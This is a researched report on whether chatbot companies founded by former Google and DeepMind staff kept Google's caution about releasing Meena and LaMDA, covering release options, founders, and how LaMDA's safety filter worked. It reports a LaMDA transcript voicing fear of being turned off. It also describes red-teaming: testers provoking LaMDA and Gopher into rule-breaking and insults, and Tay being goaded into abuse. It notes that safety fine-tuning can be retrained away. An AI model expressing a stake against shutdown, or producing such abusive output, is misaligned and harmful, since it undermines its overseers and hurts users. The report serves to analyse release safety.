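# Whether AI companies founded by former Google staff kept or dropped Google's caution about releasing chatbots

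## The companies, their founders and what counts as caution

Between 2018 and 2022 Google built some of the most capable chatbots but declined to release them, partly because their answers might do harm and partly because of brand risk, the damage a bad answer could do to the company's reputation and existing business. In those years and shortly after, several people left Google or its sister laboratory DeepMind and founded AI companies. Character.AI let anyone who registered talk to its chatbots. Mistral published a model that anyone could download and alter. Inflection released a single chatbot, Pi, which it designed to be kind. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and only some of them had worked at Google before that. The company had a working chatbot in 2022 and held it back.

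Character.AI shows the sharpest contrast with Google's caution. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had helped create LaMDA, a conversational system that Google kept closely guarded, and had co-written Google's paper about it. The paper warned of bias, inaccuracy and anthropomorphism, which means treating a machine as if it had a human personality or feelings, and which can happen even when people know they are talking to software. Yet in The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, a report from the first weeks of Character.AI's public test in autumn 2022, the two men said they had left Google to get the technology into as many hands as possible. Ignorance of the dangers cannot explain this. The caution may have come from Google's process for approving products, which no longer applied to them once they left, or they may have kept the same worries but weighed them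 differently.

Former Google employees also founded Cohere, Adept and Inworld AI in this period. Character.AI was then the only one of these companies aimed directly at consumers.

### What a company releases

A language model is a program that continues a passage of text with plausible next words. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, which for LaMDA and Character.AI was trillions of words from the internet. The program guesses each next word, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word slightly more probable. The weights contain everything the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run the model.

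A chatbot is a language model set up for conversation. Software gives the model the conversation so far, and the text the model generates next becomes the reply. A companion chatbot is a chatbot designed for friendship, role-play or emotional support.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety fine-tuning uses answers that people have labelled good or bad, so that the model gives fewer harmful ones. Moderation consists of filters and rules that block or flag harmful requests and answers. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so every copy of the model includes its effects. A filter usually runs as separate software on the developer's servers, so a person who downloads the weights can leave it out. Safety fine-tuning is harder to remove, but that person can still do so by training the model again.

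Open weights, the publishing of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it, matter greatly when comparing release policies. People often call such a release "open source". As *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains, that term covers both fully open systems, whose developers also publish the training data and code, and systems that are only downloadable, whose developers usually publish the weights and the model's design but withhold other parts.

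### Four decisions that a company can take separately

Release caution means withholding, limiting or delaying public access to an AI system because of what might go wrong. Developers also withhold systems to protect intellectual property or to stay ahead of competitors. Those reasons don't count as caution, but from outside, a model withheld for commercial reasons looks much like one withheld for safety.

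Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, wrote the usual guide to the options, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). It sorts them into six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available to other programs through an interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open. A company with a finished chatbot also has to decide how much to change the model before release and what to forbid afterwards, which Solaiman discusses separately as controls and guardrails. Together these make four decisions, which the example of an imaginary firm that has just finished a chatbot for homework help can illustrate.

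Withholding means not releasing a finished system to the public. The homework firm publishes a paper with some sample answers but lets nobody outside the firm use the chatbot. Solaiman's real cases include Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. Only the developer can study a closed system, and it can publish only flattering samples. Withholding also leaves power with the few companies rich enough to build such models. Meta instead released its language model Galactica with a public demonstration, then withdrew the demonstration within three days after members of the public pointed out risks such as the generation of disinformation. Withholding Galactica would have spared Meta the embarrassment, but its own staff would have had to find the faults.

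Under limited access, only some people can use a system, or everyone gets a weaker version. The homework firm gives two hundred teachers a login for three months before any pupil sees the product. Opening a system in steps like this is called a staged release. OpenAI set the best-known precedent in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms in between. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) adds a variant in which auditors and red-teamers (testers who attack a system on purpose) get access before the general public. Another form of limited access keeps the model on the developer's servers permanently, so the developer can watch what users do and cut them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which starts from Solaiman's gradient, lists this as "structured access".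 A staged release can fail, as it did when Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Safety work before release includes testing, safety fine-tuning and building filters. The homework firm pays testers to coax the chatbot into explaining how to make explosives, then trains it on refusals its staff wrote. This is the hardest of the four for outsiders to judge, because a week of such work and a year of it can look the same in a launch announcement. Solaiman cautions that no single control is enough and that controls do the most good when released with the system, though a company can add them long afterwards.

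Limits on use are the rules about who may use the product and for what, along with the moderation that enforces them. The rules include age limits, banned subjects and licence terms. The homework firm bars children under 13 and stops its tutor from playing a romantic partner. The choice of what to ban is never neutral. Stable Diffusion's filter, for instance, mainly stopped sexual images and let violence and gore through. Enforcement also depends on how the company provides access. A company that runs the chatbot itself can close an offender's account, but one that has published the weights will struggle to learn who breaks its licence, however strict the terms.

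A company may drop one form of caution and keep another. In autumn 2022 Character.AI released its chatbots without restricting who could try them, but each chat carried a warning that everything the characters said was made up. When a reporter asked several of the characters which race was best, their replies about equality resembled LaMDA's, which suggests that somebody had worked on bias before the launch. "Incautious" is therefore too simple a description of the company, although the warning required little of it.

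### Who founded the companies

All four companies are alumni ventures in the loose sense that at least one founder had worked at Google or DeepMind. Not every founder came directly from one of them.

| Company | Founded | Founders | Last employer before the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah (and, on some counts, Ben Mann) | OpenAI (all) |
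| Character.AI | November 2021 | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas | Google (both) |
| Inflection AI | Early 2022 | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan, Reid Hoffman | Suleyman: Greylock, after DeepMind and Google; Simonyan: DeepMind; Hoffman: Greylock |
| Mistral AI | February or April 2023 | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | Mensch: DeepMind; Lample and Lacroix: Meta |

Character.AI has the most direct link. De Freitas led the team that developed Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, and met Shazeer in October 2020 while both worked on LaMDA. Zender (2024), in *Character.AI*, reports that the two grew frustrated with Google's hesitancy and left in late 2021, although Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked them to stay.

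Inflection's connection to Google runs mainly through DeepMind. Suleyman co-founded that laboratory, moved to Google in 2019, and became a vice-president for AI products. He joined the venture capital firm Greylock in January 2022, according to Turing Post, so Google was not strictly his last employer before Inflection, though the interval was short. Simonyan had been a DeepMind researcher, but Hoffman had not. Hoffman founded the networking site LinkedIn and had been a partner at Greylock since 2009. The founders' backgrounds are an imperfect guide to what Inflection inherited, because the company also recruited AI specialists from Google and Meta within its first month, according to NBC Miami.

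Mensch was the only Mistral founder who came from Google's DeepMind. École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023) reports that he spent nearly three years there and that Mistral was founded in February 2023, though IBM's *What is Mistral AI?* gives April. Lample and Lacroix had spent their careers at Meta, where Lample helped create the language model LLaMA. Judging by the number of founders from each company, Meta is more likely than Google to have shaped Mistral's habits.

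Anthropic is the furthest removed from Google. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, counts seven people who quit OpenAI to start it. Other lists include an eighth, Ben Mann, who left OpenAI with the group and has been at Anthropic since its founding. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, traces the discrepancy to a footnote in the company's share prospectus, which describes Mann as "often referred to as a co-founder" and leaves him out of the group that controls the founders' votes. Under either count, all the founders came from OpenAI.

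Anthropic's connection to Google is older. Dario Amodei worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research teams, in 2015 and 2016, and wrote the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with colleagues there. Olah had also worked at Google Brain. But Amodei left before Google built and withheld the chatbots at issue. He then spent about four years at OpenAI, where he worked on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages. According to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), he left OpenAI amid disagreements over how to develop AI safely. Any caution he brought to Anthropic could therefore have come from what he learned at OpenAI or what he disliked there, as well as from Google.

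### Google Brain and DeepMind before 2023

For most of this period, "Google" meant two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain was a US-based team inside Google Research. DeepMind started in Britain in 2010 as an independent company. Google bought it in 2014, for $500 million according to Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain*, and it stayed in Britain as a separate unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Next Web describes an internal rivalry between the two laboratories.

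Google Brain and DeepMind became one unit, Google DeepMind, on 20 April 2023. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) presents the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind competitors. Later accounts often use the new name for the old DeepMind laboratory. IBM, for example, describes Mensch as "formerly of Google DeepMind", although he did his research at DeepMind before the merger.

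The division affects what each founder could have learned. Shazeer and De Freitas worked on the chatbots that Google withheld. Mensch and Simonyan worked for a different laboratory, with its own managers and models, and their jobs at DeepMind are no evidence that either took part in the decisions about LaMDA. The two laboratories had similar records on access, however. When Solaiman charted prominent AI systems released or announced between 2018 and 2022, Google and DeepMind most often kept theirs fully closed, while OpenAI most often restricted access without closing it off. The chart is not exhaustive and does not give the companies' reasons. Still, it suggests that people who left DeepMind had also worked for a company that kept its models closed, and that Anthropic's founders had most recently worked for one that took a middle course, OpenAI.

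### Three questions to ask of each release

Statements of principle are a poor guide to who kept Google's caution, because every company concerned has made them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Google DeepMind (2023) promised to be "bold and responsible" when it announced the merger. De Freitas said that Character.AI was trying to educate people. Conduct is more informative, and can be judged by what a company knew about the risks, what it did about them before release, and what commercial cost it accepted in doing so.

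Research papers, test results and warnings from staff or outsiders can show what a company knew about the risks. Only what it knew when it decided to launch is relevant. A harm that nobody had described in 2022 cannot count against a launch that year in the way that a harm described in the founders' own paper can. The founders of Character.AI have the fullest record of such knowledge, because they co-wrote a paper that listed the dangers.

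This report judges whether a company acted cautiously by what it did before it released its chatbot. A filter that a company adds after a scandal may protect later users, and the company deserves credit for that, but the filter is a repair and doesn't count as caution about the release. A published safety method also doesn't prove that the company used it in the product.

The business a company loses by delaying a chatbot helps to show whether the delay reflects caution or convenience. Google earned its money elsewhere, and a chatbot that gave offensive or false answers might have hurt that business, so delay was to some extent in its commercial interest. A start-up with no other income loses users and revenue with each month of delay, and its investors may not wait, so the same delay is stronger evidence of caution in a start-up than in Google. Nobody can observe the customers a withheld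 product would have won, but the dates of rivals' launches and the size of the market they found give a rough idea of the loss. A founder's own later account of the sacrifice is weaker evidence.

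## Google builds chatbots and does not release them, 2018 to 2022

In March 2016 Microsoft put an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Within hours, users goaded it into posting racist and misogynistic abuse and expressing support for Adolf Hitler, and Microsoft took it down. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized the same week for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

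*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that some Google employees thought of Tay when they worried about their own company's chatbot a few years later. The Wall Street Journal published the article in early 2023, and Fox Business republished it. Much of what outsiders know about the refusals inside Google comes from this article, which draws on a few named people, a Google spokesman and many unnamed sources.

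Google adopted its general rules for AI in 2018, prompted by military work rather than chatbots. Employees had protested against Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract that used AI to identify and track potential drone targets. Google dropped the project, and Sundar Pichai announced seven AI Principles. Google wrote that AI applications should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy by design, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be available for uses that fit the other principles. The company also said it would not pursue weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, or technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

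The important part for chatbots is a test of benefit against risk. Google promised to proceed where it believed that the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", and to add safety constraints where there was a material risk of harm. Google alone applies the test, which does not quantify benefits or risks, so two honest reviewers could disagree about the same chatbot. Google also promised to consider scale, meaning whether the use of a technology would have a significant impact. On that reading, a chatbot inside a Google product has to meet a stricter standard than the same chatbot from an unknown start-up.

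However, the principle on safety provides for testing AI "in constrained environments" where appropriate, which is roughly what happens in a staged release. When Google's managers later refused even limited releases, they made a judgement that the principles allowed but did not require.

### Meena, January 2020

Around the time Pichai announced the principles, Daniel De Freitas, then an engineer at Google's YouTube, started a chatbot as a side project. Google kept it secret until January 2020, when *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented it as Meena. De Freitas signed the paper with his other surname, Adiwardana. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation.

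The team devised its own measure of quality. Paid raters chatted with Meena about anything they liked, in about 100 conversations of at least 14 turns each, and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The score is the average of the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific. A dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time on a fixed set of prompts but was never specific, so it scored 35%. People scored 86%, Meena 79%, and Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize four years running, 56%.

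The 79% score was for the full system, which included a filter and an adjusted method of choosing words. The best model without them scored 72%. Versions of Meena with lower perplexity, meaning less uncertainty about the next word, scored higher, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the score (R² = 0.93). Since better training lowers perplexity, the team had good reason to think they could build a chatbot as sensible and specific as a person.

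The score is weak evidence of whether Meena was safe to release. Adiwardana and colleagues state that the raters had no incentive to provoke the chatbot. Tay had failed because users provoked it. A cruel remark could also get full marks if it was sensible and specific.

In the accompanying blog post, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) gave Google's reason for not offering a public demo. They wrote that safety and bias were a key focus and that, given the challenges, "we are not currently releasing an external research demo". They added that Google was weighing the risks and benefits of releasing the trained model itself and might do so within months. MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* called the wait for a demo "probably a good thing" and reminded readers of Tay.

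This blog post is among the better evidence for Google's motives because it appeared almost three years before ChatGPT, when nobody at Google yet had to explain falling behind. De Freitas put his name to the post's safety reason for withholding Meena about two years before he started a chatbot company. He may not have agreed with it, since researchers writing on a company blog present the company's position, and a former colleague said the team wanted to release Meena.

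### The requests that Google refused

The former colleague is Gaurav Nemade, a Google product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020 and spoke to the reporters under his own name. He said the team had asked to release Meena at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-2, but Google's leaders refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness. Google's spokesman confirmed part of this account. He said the chatbot had been through many reviews and that Google had barred it from wider release "for various reasons over the years", which could include safety as well as other concerns.

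Noam Shazeer, a longtime Google Brain engineer, later joined the project. He had helped develop the Transformer, the model design behind almost all chatbots since. The team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer then pressed Google to give outside researchers access to it, add it to Google Assistant, and hold a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly rebuffed them, and at least once said that the program fell short of company standards for safety and fairness. Fox Business attributes all of this to people it does not name.

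The request about Assistant seems to have got furthest. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, again according to unnamed people, but executives stopped short of a public demo. More than 500 million people a month used Assistant for simple tasks such as checking the weather, so a faulty chatbot there would have reached a very large public at once. Giving researchers access would have been a far smaller step. A few dozen academics who knew they were testing an unfinished program would have run little risk, and they might have found faults that Google's own staff had missed.

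Google defended itself by saying that a research prototype is far from a reliable product that is safe for daily use. This is a fair reason for keeping LaMDA out of Assistant, but a weaker one for refusing outside researchers access, since they work with prototypes all the time.

When Pichai tried to keep the two men at Google in 2021, he did not promise to release LaMDA, according to the same unnamed people. Both men declined to be interviewed for the report, but Shazeer had said in a video interview that the matter caused "a bit of a stir inside of Google" and that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". His remarks support the outline of the anonymous account, but they do not show which requests Google refused or why.

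### A disputed departure and a prepared demonstration

While Google was declining to release LaMDA, it was in a dispute with Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at the company, over a paper about the dangers of such systems. Gebru said in late 2020 that Google had fired her for refusing to retract the paper and for then complaining in an email to colleagues. Google said it had not fired her and that the research was not rigorous enough.

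The dispute was about a publication, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots. If Gebru's account is right, Google's managers were more willing to keep a risky system private than to let an employee describe its risks in public, as a company worried about its reputation would be. The episode reveals little about motives if, as Google maintained, it was an argument about research quality. Either way, it made language models a sensitive subject for Google. Jeff Dean, then head of research, tried to show that the company was still committed to responsible AI, and in May 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group.

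A week after that promise, Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference. The audience heard two prerecorded conversations, one with LaMDA answering as the dwarf planet Pluto and the other as a paper airplane. Researchers had prepared them days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai, according to people briefed on the matter. Nobody outside the company could ask the chatbot questions, so the audience could not tell how often it failed.

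Google was open about the kinds of failure it feared. In *LaMDA*, the blog post that accompanied the demonstration, two Google vice-presidents wrote that a model trained on language can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech or repeat misleading information, and that people can misuse it even when its training text is carefully vetted. They called minimising such risks "our highest priority" and said that the most important question was whether a technology adhered to the AI Principles. They also said that Google was working to bring conversational abilities into more of its products, so the company had delayed LaMDA rather than abandoned it. Meanwhile, researchers kept working to make its answers safer.

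### The sentience claim and AI Test Kitchen, 2022

As part of that work, staff in Google's Responsible AI group talked to chatbots based on LaMDA to see whether they would produce hate speech. One of the testers, Blake Lemoine, came to believe that the system was sentient. He collected transcripts, including one in which the chatbot described itself as a person and expressed a fear of being turned off, and submitted an argument to the company. *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google put Lemoine on leave in early June 2022 for breaching confidentiality, because he had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had spoken to a member of the US House Judiciary Committee. A company spokesperson said that nothing supported his claim and that there was "lots of evidence against it", and Google later fired him.

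Researchers outside Google were sceptical too. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute pointed out that people, including Google engineers, are prone to anthropomorphise on even the shallowest signals. Lemoine's claim is poor evidence about LaMDA's inner life, but it is somewhat better evidence of how talking to such a program can affect a user, since he was a trained engineer who had set out to look for faults. He was only one tester, though, and most of the others did not reach his conclusion.

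Lemoine is also the named source for the only report of a planned release. He said Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but decided against it after his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. He was in a good position to know about the controversy, but it is less clear that he knew why Google made the decision, and Google had fired him by the time he told the reporters this. Google's recorded response is that his concerns lacked merit and that his disclosures broke its employment and data-security policies. That response does not establish whether Google dropped a release because of him.

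At that conference Google announced an improved model, LaMDA 2, and an app with three demonstrations of it, according to Engadget's *Google’s AI Test Kitchen lets you experiment with its natural language model*. The app opened on 25 August 2022, three months after the announcement. People could ask for access, and SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) quotes Google's plan to admit "small groups of users in the U.S." gradually.

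Google released AI Test Kitchen in stages and limited what users could do with it. According to 9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts*, they could name a place and explore it in imagination, name a goal and have LaMDA break it into smaller tasks, or hold a conversation about dogs. Keeping the conversation to dogs gave the chatbot few occasions to discuss race or give medical advice. Google had also hired people to attack the system before it opened. ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* quotes the company's announcement that they had "uncovered additional harmful, yet subtle, outputs".

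Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Warkentin (2022), writing for Google, said the company had reached a point where "external feedback is the next, most helpful step to improve LaMDA". De Freitas and Shazeer had wanted outsiders to try the chatbot at least a year earlier. Google may have been right that LaMDA was not ready then, but it conceded in its announcement that internal testing could improve the system only to a limited extent.

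Press coverage of LaMDA mentioned Lemoine's claim. The Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient* (2022) used the claim in its headline to identify the chatbot. A company worried about its reputation would have wanted to avoid that kind of attention.

### Harm to users, reputation and advertising

Google's managers had at least three possible motives for holding back. The chatbot might harm its users, its mistakes might damage Google's reputation, or it might hurt the search advertising that paid for almost everything else. These motives are hard to separate because one false statement about medicine, for example, could injure a user, embarrass the company and make people trust its search results less.

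There is good evidence, mostly from Google itself, that concern about harm to users was a motive. The company gave safety and bias as its reason in 2020 and listed the dangers again in 2021, before a rival's success had put it under pressure to explain itself. Nemade confirms that its leaders gave the same reason in private. In December 2022, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, still spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges", as Curry (2022) reports in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*. His words are weaker evidence than the earlier posts because ChatGPT was out by then and Google needed to explain its own absence from the market.

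The evidence that Google was protecting its brand is at least as strong, and it comes from the company's leaders. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google was losing its lead to less cautious competitors. Dean replied that the company had much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving "more conservatively" for that reason, according to the CNBC report that Newsio (2022) reposted. Gizmodo, which also relied on CNBC, understood Dean and Pichai to mean that a Google chatbot's errors could harm people's opinion of Google's more trusted products. This explanation is more credible because it was less flattering to Google than saying it was protecting users.

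Pichai returned to the subject in October 2025, saying in NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* that Google had not got its chatbot to a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". If harm to users were the whole concern, it would matter little that the product came from Google, because a dangerous answer is just as dangerous from an unknown company. He also said that there was "a lot of risk" in releasing it at that point, without saying for whom. Google's co-founder Brin (2025) said more bluntly in *Google Origins and AI Futures* that the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Both men were speaking after Google had caught up, and both were expected to entertain an audience.

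Brand risk also explains the smaller refusals better. A trial with outside researchers would have endangered few people, but any of the researchers could have published an embarrassing transcript. Google also supposedly dropped a release in May 2022, and if Lemoine is right about the cause, it did so because of a controversy rather than because LaMDA had failed a test. The controversy arguably revealed a danger, that users might take the chatbot for a person, but Google opened AI Test Kitchen three months later while denying that Lemoine's concerns had any merit.

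Protecting search advertising is the motive with the weakest support. Search ads accounted for most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2022. Fox Business reports that executives were wary of how public AI demos might affect that business, citing unnamed current and former employees and others familiar with the company. These sources don't make clear how the demos would hurt it. A chatbot's mistakes might drive people away from Google's search engine, in which case the brand risk would also be a risk to revenue. Or people might be satisfied with the chatbot's answer and never click on an ad.

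Google may also have held back its chatbots to protect its existing business, and there are hints of this. De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots would revolutionise search, and executives worried that summarised answers would deprive news sites and other publishers of visitors. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search engine, acknowledged the concern about publishers on the record in February 2023. But no named executive has said that Google held LaMDA back to protect its advertisements, and some of the company's conduct suggests otherwise. According to Elizabeth Reid, then vice-president of search, staff had been demonstrating search products with LaMDA-like answers internally since early 2022. A demo about dogs or a trial for fifty academics would also have taken no advertising revenue.

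Google probably held its chatbots back for fear of both harm and embarrassment, with fear of embarrassment deciding the cases where the danger to users was small. Some of the delay may also have been neglect rather than caution. Brin said that Google "underinvested" and did not take the technology as seriously as it should have after its researchers published the Transformer in 2017.

### DeepMind's models and its list of risks

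Nobody has reported similar quarrels over release at DeepMind, which published detailed papers about its language models but did not let the public use them. In December 2021 it described Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Meena. In 2022 it described Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text, and Flamingo, which could answer questions about pictures.

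Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, tested Gopher on 152 tasks and found that it beat the best existing language models on about 81% of those that allowed a comparison. They also turned it into a chatbot by starting each conversation with a written description that told the model, among other things, to be "respectful, polite, and inclusive". Larger versions of the model gave more toxic replies to toxic prompts when the description was left out, but not when it was included.

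The chatbot was still unreliable. It named the wrong winner of the 2021 US Open women's tennis title, got a famous equation wrong, and then denied being uncertain about its answers. When another team used Gopher itself to write hostile questions for the chatbot, the chatbot responded with discriminatory jokes and insults. It sometimes mentioned the rule against a subject just before breaking it. DeepMind therefore knew that instructing a chatbot to be polite was not enough to make it safe.

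Rae and colleagues argued that developers can deal with many harms better after the main training than during it. Developers rarely train large models because it is so expensive, so mistakes made in training are slow to correct, whereas fine-tuning and monitoring can change quickly. What counts as safe also depends on the use. A chatbot should avoid toxic language, for example, but a translation program may need to reproduce it. The later measures they listed included "controlled or staged release strategies". They admitted that the argument fails where the later measures do not work, and they accepted a share of responsibility for safety in any application that used Gopher.

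The view that safety should be handled in the application can support opposite policies. A laboratory that holds it may keep its model private and supervise every use, or publish the raw model and leave safety to whoever builds the application. DeepMind took the first course. Its papers do not fully explain why, and a wish to keep expensive research secret would have led to the same result as caution. DeepMind had no search engine of its own to protect, though its parent company did.

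Two later founders were among Gopher's roughly 80 authors. Arthur Mensch, who later co-founded Mistral, worked on tests of how well the model answered factual questions without looking anything up. Karén Simonyan, who later co-founded Inflection, worked on making models cheaper to train and run. The paper credits neither with the analysis of toxic replies, the dialogue experiments or the discussion of safety. As co-authors, they had every opportunity to know about Gopher's failings, but their authorship doesn't show that they helped decide what to do about them.

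The same month, DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which listed 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or sensitive information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like conversation, and wider effects on jobs, access and the environment. The paper marked each risk as already observed or anticipated, and illustrated it with an invented exchange. One observed case was a medical chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that doctors had tested with a fictitious patient. When asked whether the patient should commit suicide, it replied "I think you should".

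The risks that Weidinger and colleagues listed under human-like conversation were mostly forecasts. They expected language models to make new products possible, including "companionship agents". They warned that users might credit a fluent chatbot with empathy or a stable identity and trust it too far. In their invented example, an anxious and sad user asks for therapy or a friend, and the chatbot replies that it is a fully qualified therapist. People might also blame the chatbot for its mistakes and overlook the company that made it. They classed all these risks as anticipated. Six months later, Lemoine announced his belief that LaMDA was sentient.

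Weidinger and colleagues listed limits on access and permitted uses as one remedy among several, alongside better training data and technical protection for privacy, but did not conclude that laboratories should withhold their models. They did not study the benefits of language models, so they could not judge whether a release was worth the risk. Other researchers widely adopted their classification. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used an updated version as the starting point for its own scheme, partly because the DeepMind papers were among the most cited it had found. All four companies founded by former Google or DeepMind staff released their first chatbots or models after the classification came out, so their staff could have read it first.

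## How LaMDA was made safer, and what its authors said was missing

In the LaMDA paper, published in January 2022, Google's researchers cite DeepMind's list of risks and explain, step by step, how they tried to reduce some of them. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer are listed second and fourth of about 60 authors, with a footnote reading "Work done while at Google" because both had left by then. The acknowledgements include Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded Inflection soon afterwards.

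The paper does not identify who wrote each section, so De Freitas and Shazeer may not have written any of its warnings, though both put their names to the paper. Suleyman's mention in the acknowledgments is much weaker evidence of what he knew, since he may only have commented on a draft.

### The rules and the people who applied them

The team began by writing down what LaMDA should never say. It derived the rules from Google's AI Principles and sorted them into three groups:

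- Harm: anything that could directly help someone cause serious harm, including self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse; instructions for harmful activities; gratuitous gore, shocking profanity and sexual content; medical, safety and financial advice; promotion of alcohol, gambling, tobacco, weapons and similar goods; personal information that could lead to identity theft; and remarks that condone violence, belittle its victims or deny atrocities.
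- Injustice towards groups of people: incitement to hatred, slurs and stereotypes, dehumanising comparisons, claims that a group is inferior or evil, claims of superiority that justify discrimination or violence, calls to subjugate a group, and insults about whom a person is attracted to.
- Misinformation and divisive opinion: demonstrably false theories, statements that contradict expert consensus, conspiracy theories, and support for or opposition to a political candidate or party.

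None of LaMDA's safety rules forbids it from posing as a human or encouraging a lonely person to keep talking. The team knew the rules were incomplete and named LaMDA's "potential to exploit user trust or manipulate users" as a subject for later research.

To get examples of good and bad answers, Google asked employees, volunteers and paid crowdworkers to hold about 8,000 conversations with the chatbot, totaling about 48,000 turns. In natural conversations, participants could talk about anything. In sensitive ones, they raised a subject they considered controversial or uncomfortable, and in adversarial ones, they tried to provoke the chatbot into breaking the rules. The team switched off all safety filters for these conversations and warned the participants that it had done so.

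Three other crowdworkers then read each answer and the conversation before it, and marked whether the answer broke any of the rules. An answer counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of the three saw no violation. Of 48,348 answers, 41,810 (about 86%) were safe. Harm was the most common violation, found in 5,570 answers, compared with 2,560 for bias and 1,260 for misinformation. Some answers had more than one violation.

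All the participants were in the United States. Of those who talked to LaMDA and answered a demographic survey, more than half were between 25 and 34. The surveys' age groups start at 18, which suggests that the team had no examples of how a 14-year-old talks to a chatbot.

### How the labels became a filter

The largest version of LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. The team fine-tuned this model both to write answers and to grade them. Each training example for grading contained a conversation, an answer, the name of a quality such as "unsafe" or "interesting", and the crowdworkers' rating. The model learned from thousands of these examples to predict how people would rate new answers.

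When a user writes something, LaMDA generates several candidate answers and estimates the probability that each is safe. It drops every candidate that falls below a fixed threshold, ranks the rest by the following formula, and shows the user the winner:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

P is the model's estimate of the probability that raters would apply the label. "Sensible" and "specific" have the same meanings as for Meena. "Interesting" was a new label for answers that were likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or that were unexpected, witty or insightful. The team gave sensibleness three times the weight of each of the others because this worked well in its trials.

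Suppose a user asks how to liven up a bonfire party, and the safety threshold is 0.80. The candidate responses and probabilities here are invented.

| Candidate answer | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds like fun." | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.09 |
| "Ask everyone to bring a ghost story and vote for the best." | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 4.20 |
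| "Get your guests to take turns jumping over the flames." | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 4.40 |

The third answer is the most interesting and has the highest score, 3 × 0.85 + 0.95 + 0.90 = 4.40. But its probability of being safe is only 0.30, so the filter removes it before the ranking starts. The answer about ghost stories then ranks above the bland first answer, 4.20 to 3.09, and is shown to the user.

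LaMDA rejects any answer that scores below a safety threshold, however witty it is. Above the threshold, being safer doesn't improve an answer's chance of being chosen. The team suggested that different applications might need different levels of safety, and that developers could set these by adjusting the threshold, without retraining the model. A developer who wanted a livelier chatbot could lower the threshold just as easily.

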